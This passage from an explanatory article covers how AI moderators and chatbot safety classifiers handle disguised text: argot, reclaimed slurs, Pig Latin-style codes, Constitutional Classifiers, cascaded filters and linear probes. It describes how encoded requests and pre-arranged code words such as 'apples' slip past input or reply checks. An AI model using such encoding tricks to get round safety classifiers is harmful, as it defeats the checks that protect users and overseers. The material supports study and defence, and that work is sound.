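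Argot words are difficult to define without examples of their use. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums. For one forum, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the words when given only the word and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3 per cent correctly. A moderator that sees one message at a time does not have such examples.

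Models can misjudge text even when it isn't disguised. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the people they once targeted now also use among themselves, sometimes with pride. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for which members of those communities had labelled them.

The models could read every word, but their agreement with the community members was close to chance, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. WildGuard flagged every friendly use as harmful, although its developers had designed it for requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Explaining the difference between friendly and hostile uses improved some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved most, but largely because it became more lenient towards both kinds of post. Several of the models were already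 old by 2026, so newer ones may do better, but better reading alone would not enable them to tell friendly uses from hostile ones.

### Harmless messages in disguise

The warning in *SinoGlyphBench* included the rule "Obfuscation itself is not a violation". A moderator following this rule should judge a disguised message as it would the same message in ordinary spelling. Wang and colleagues also caution against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect, creative typography and mistakes can look odd too.

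The history of word codes supports this rule. A moderator that removed everything in code would remove Boubée's letter to his school friend, most of the costermongers' talk in the beer-shops and any child's first attempt at Pig Latin. Under the rule, it also doesn't matter whether "meuf" still counts as a disguise, because a harmless remark about a woman is acceptable either way. De Kock and colleagues point out that even on the extremist forums, members use their special vocabulary for harmless subjects, and one post in their examples used it to recommend exercise.

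Disguising harmless posts made the models 5.6 percentage points more likely to flag them. The models may have treated the odd spelling as suspicious or misread it as something offensive. The tests cannot show whether the rule itself helped, because it was only one part of the warning.

### A trained safety classifier

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when deciding which requests a chatbot should refuse. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety training has sometimes covered encoded text less well than plain text. One remedy is a separate classifier that checks users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

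Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed results for such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden requests, had a language model produce examples of both, and trained classifiers on them. They also translated and reworded the examples so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden request in different forms. The rules for the main automated test concerned chemical weapons.

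Sharma and colleagues tested the chatbot on attempts to get forbidden information that were not in the training data. It refused more than 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. The classifiers also made it refuse 38 more of every 10,000 ordinary requests and use 23.7 per cent more computing. The tests covered only one dangerous subject, so they are weak evidence of how well a similar classifier would recognise disguised insults on a forum.

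Anthropic later greatly reduced the extra computing the system needs. Its post announcing the new version, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, puts that extra computing at about 1 per cent and wrongful refusals at 0.05 per cent, or 5 in every 10,000, which it calls an 87 per cent drop. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), includes a fairer comparison with the team's own rebuilt version of the earlier design, which refused about 7 requests in every 10,000. The new design improved on that only modestly. The paper does not give a detection rate comparable to the earlier 95 per cent. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found one serious weakness.

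Sharma and colleagues treated codes more strictly than Wang and colleagues did. They trained the classifier for incoming messages to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, because the classifier that checked the replies could not interpret coded ones. A forum moderator needs this rule less because it can read the earlier messages before it decides. The stricter rule could block a harmless word game, but the small number of extra refusals suggests this is rare.

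### A weak filter in front of a strong reader

Having a strong model check every message is expensive, so developers often run a cheaper check first. *Exstill* (2026) describes several such arrangements. For GPT-5's reasoning models, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out messages by topic and a reasoning model to decide whether the chatbot could show its answer. Google's system passed about 8 per cent of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

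The drawback is that the stronger model can judge only what the cheaper check passes on. Suppose that the detective forum's keyword filter lists "butler" and sends only the messages containing it to a language model. The model could probably read "the utlerbay did it" without difficulty, but it never receives the message. A better first check reduces the problem without removing it. If the first check passes on 60 per cent of the disguised spoilers and the model recognises 95 per cent of those, the forum catches 57 per cent:

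0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

Even a perfect model would raise this only to 60 per cent.

Passing more messages to a larger model narrows the gap but takes more computation. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) put a small classifier in front of a model about fifty times its size. When the share of users' messages passed to the larger model rose from 43 to 62 per cent, the F1 score rose from 77.4 to 81.1.

The same gap exists when a filter that uses little computation protects a chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues narrowed it by using the chatbot for the first check. As a chatbot processes a message, it produces internal numbers that reflect its interpretation of the text so far. A simple calculation on these numbers, called a linear probe, estimates whether the conversation is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot already produces the numbers. It may also detect "utlerbay" if the chatbot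 has decoded the word as "butler", which a keyword filter cannot do.

The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. It could err on the side of flagging because the classifier checked flagged conversations instead of the system refusing them at once. But a probe must learn which internal patterns indicate harm, and it may not have learned them for every disguise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work on training models to better resist disguised text.

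### Checking the reply

A check on the chatbot's reply can catch what a check on the question missed. If a user asks "did the utlerbay do it?" and the chatbot answers "Yes, the butler poisoned the soup", even a keyword filter will find "butler" in the answer. The filter doesn't need to decode the question, because the chatbot has already done so. Anthropic's classifiers check the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through, but a check that runs separately may finish after the user has read the answer.

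Checking only the chatbot's reply doesn't work if the reply is in code too. If a user tells the chatbot to say "apples" whenever it means "stairs", and it later replies "The body is under the apples", a classifier can't tell from the reply alone what "apples" means. It also needs the message in which the user explained the code.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate checks on questions and replies with a single classifier that reads both together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and 2 in about 226,000 against the new one. The earlier rate would have produced about 4 in the second test, so the difference could easily be chance. The new classifier also needed 50 per cent more computing until the lighter first check reduced the total. The apples example is a better argument for the new design, because a classifier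 that sees only the reply lacks the information it needs, however capable it is.
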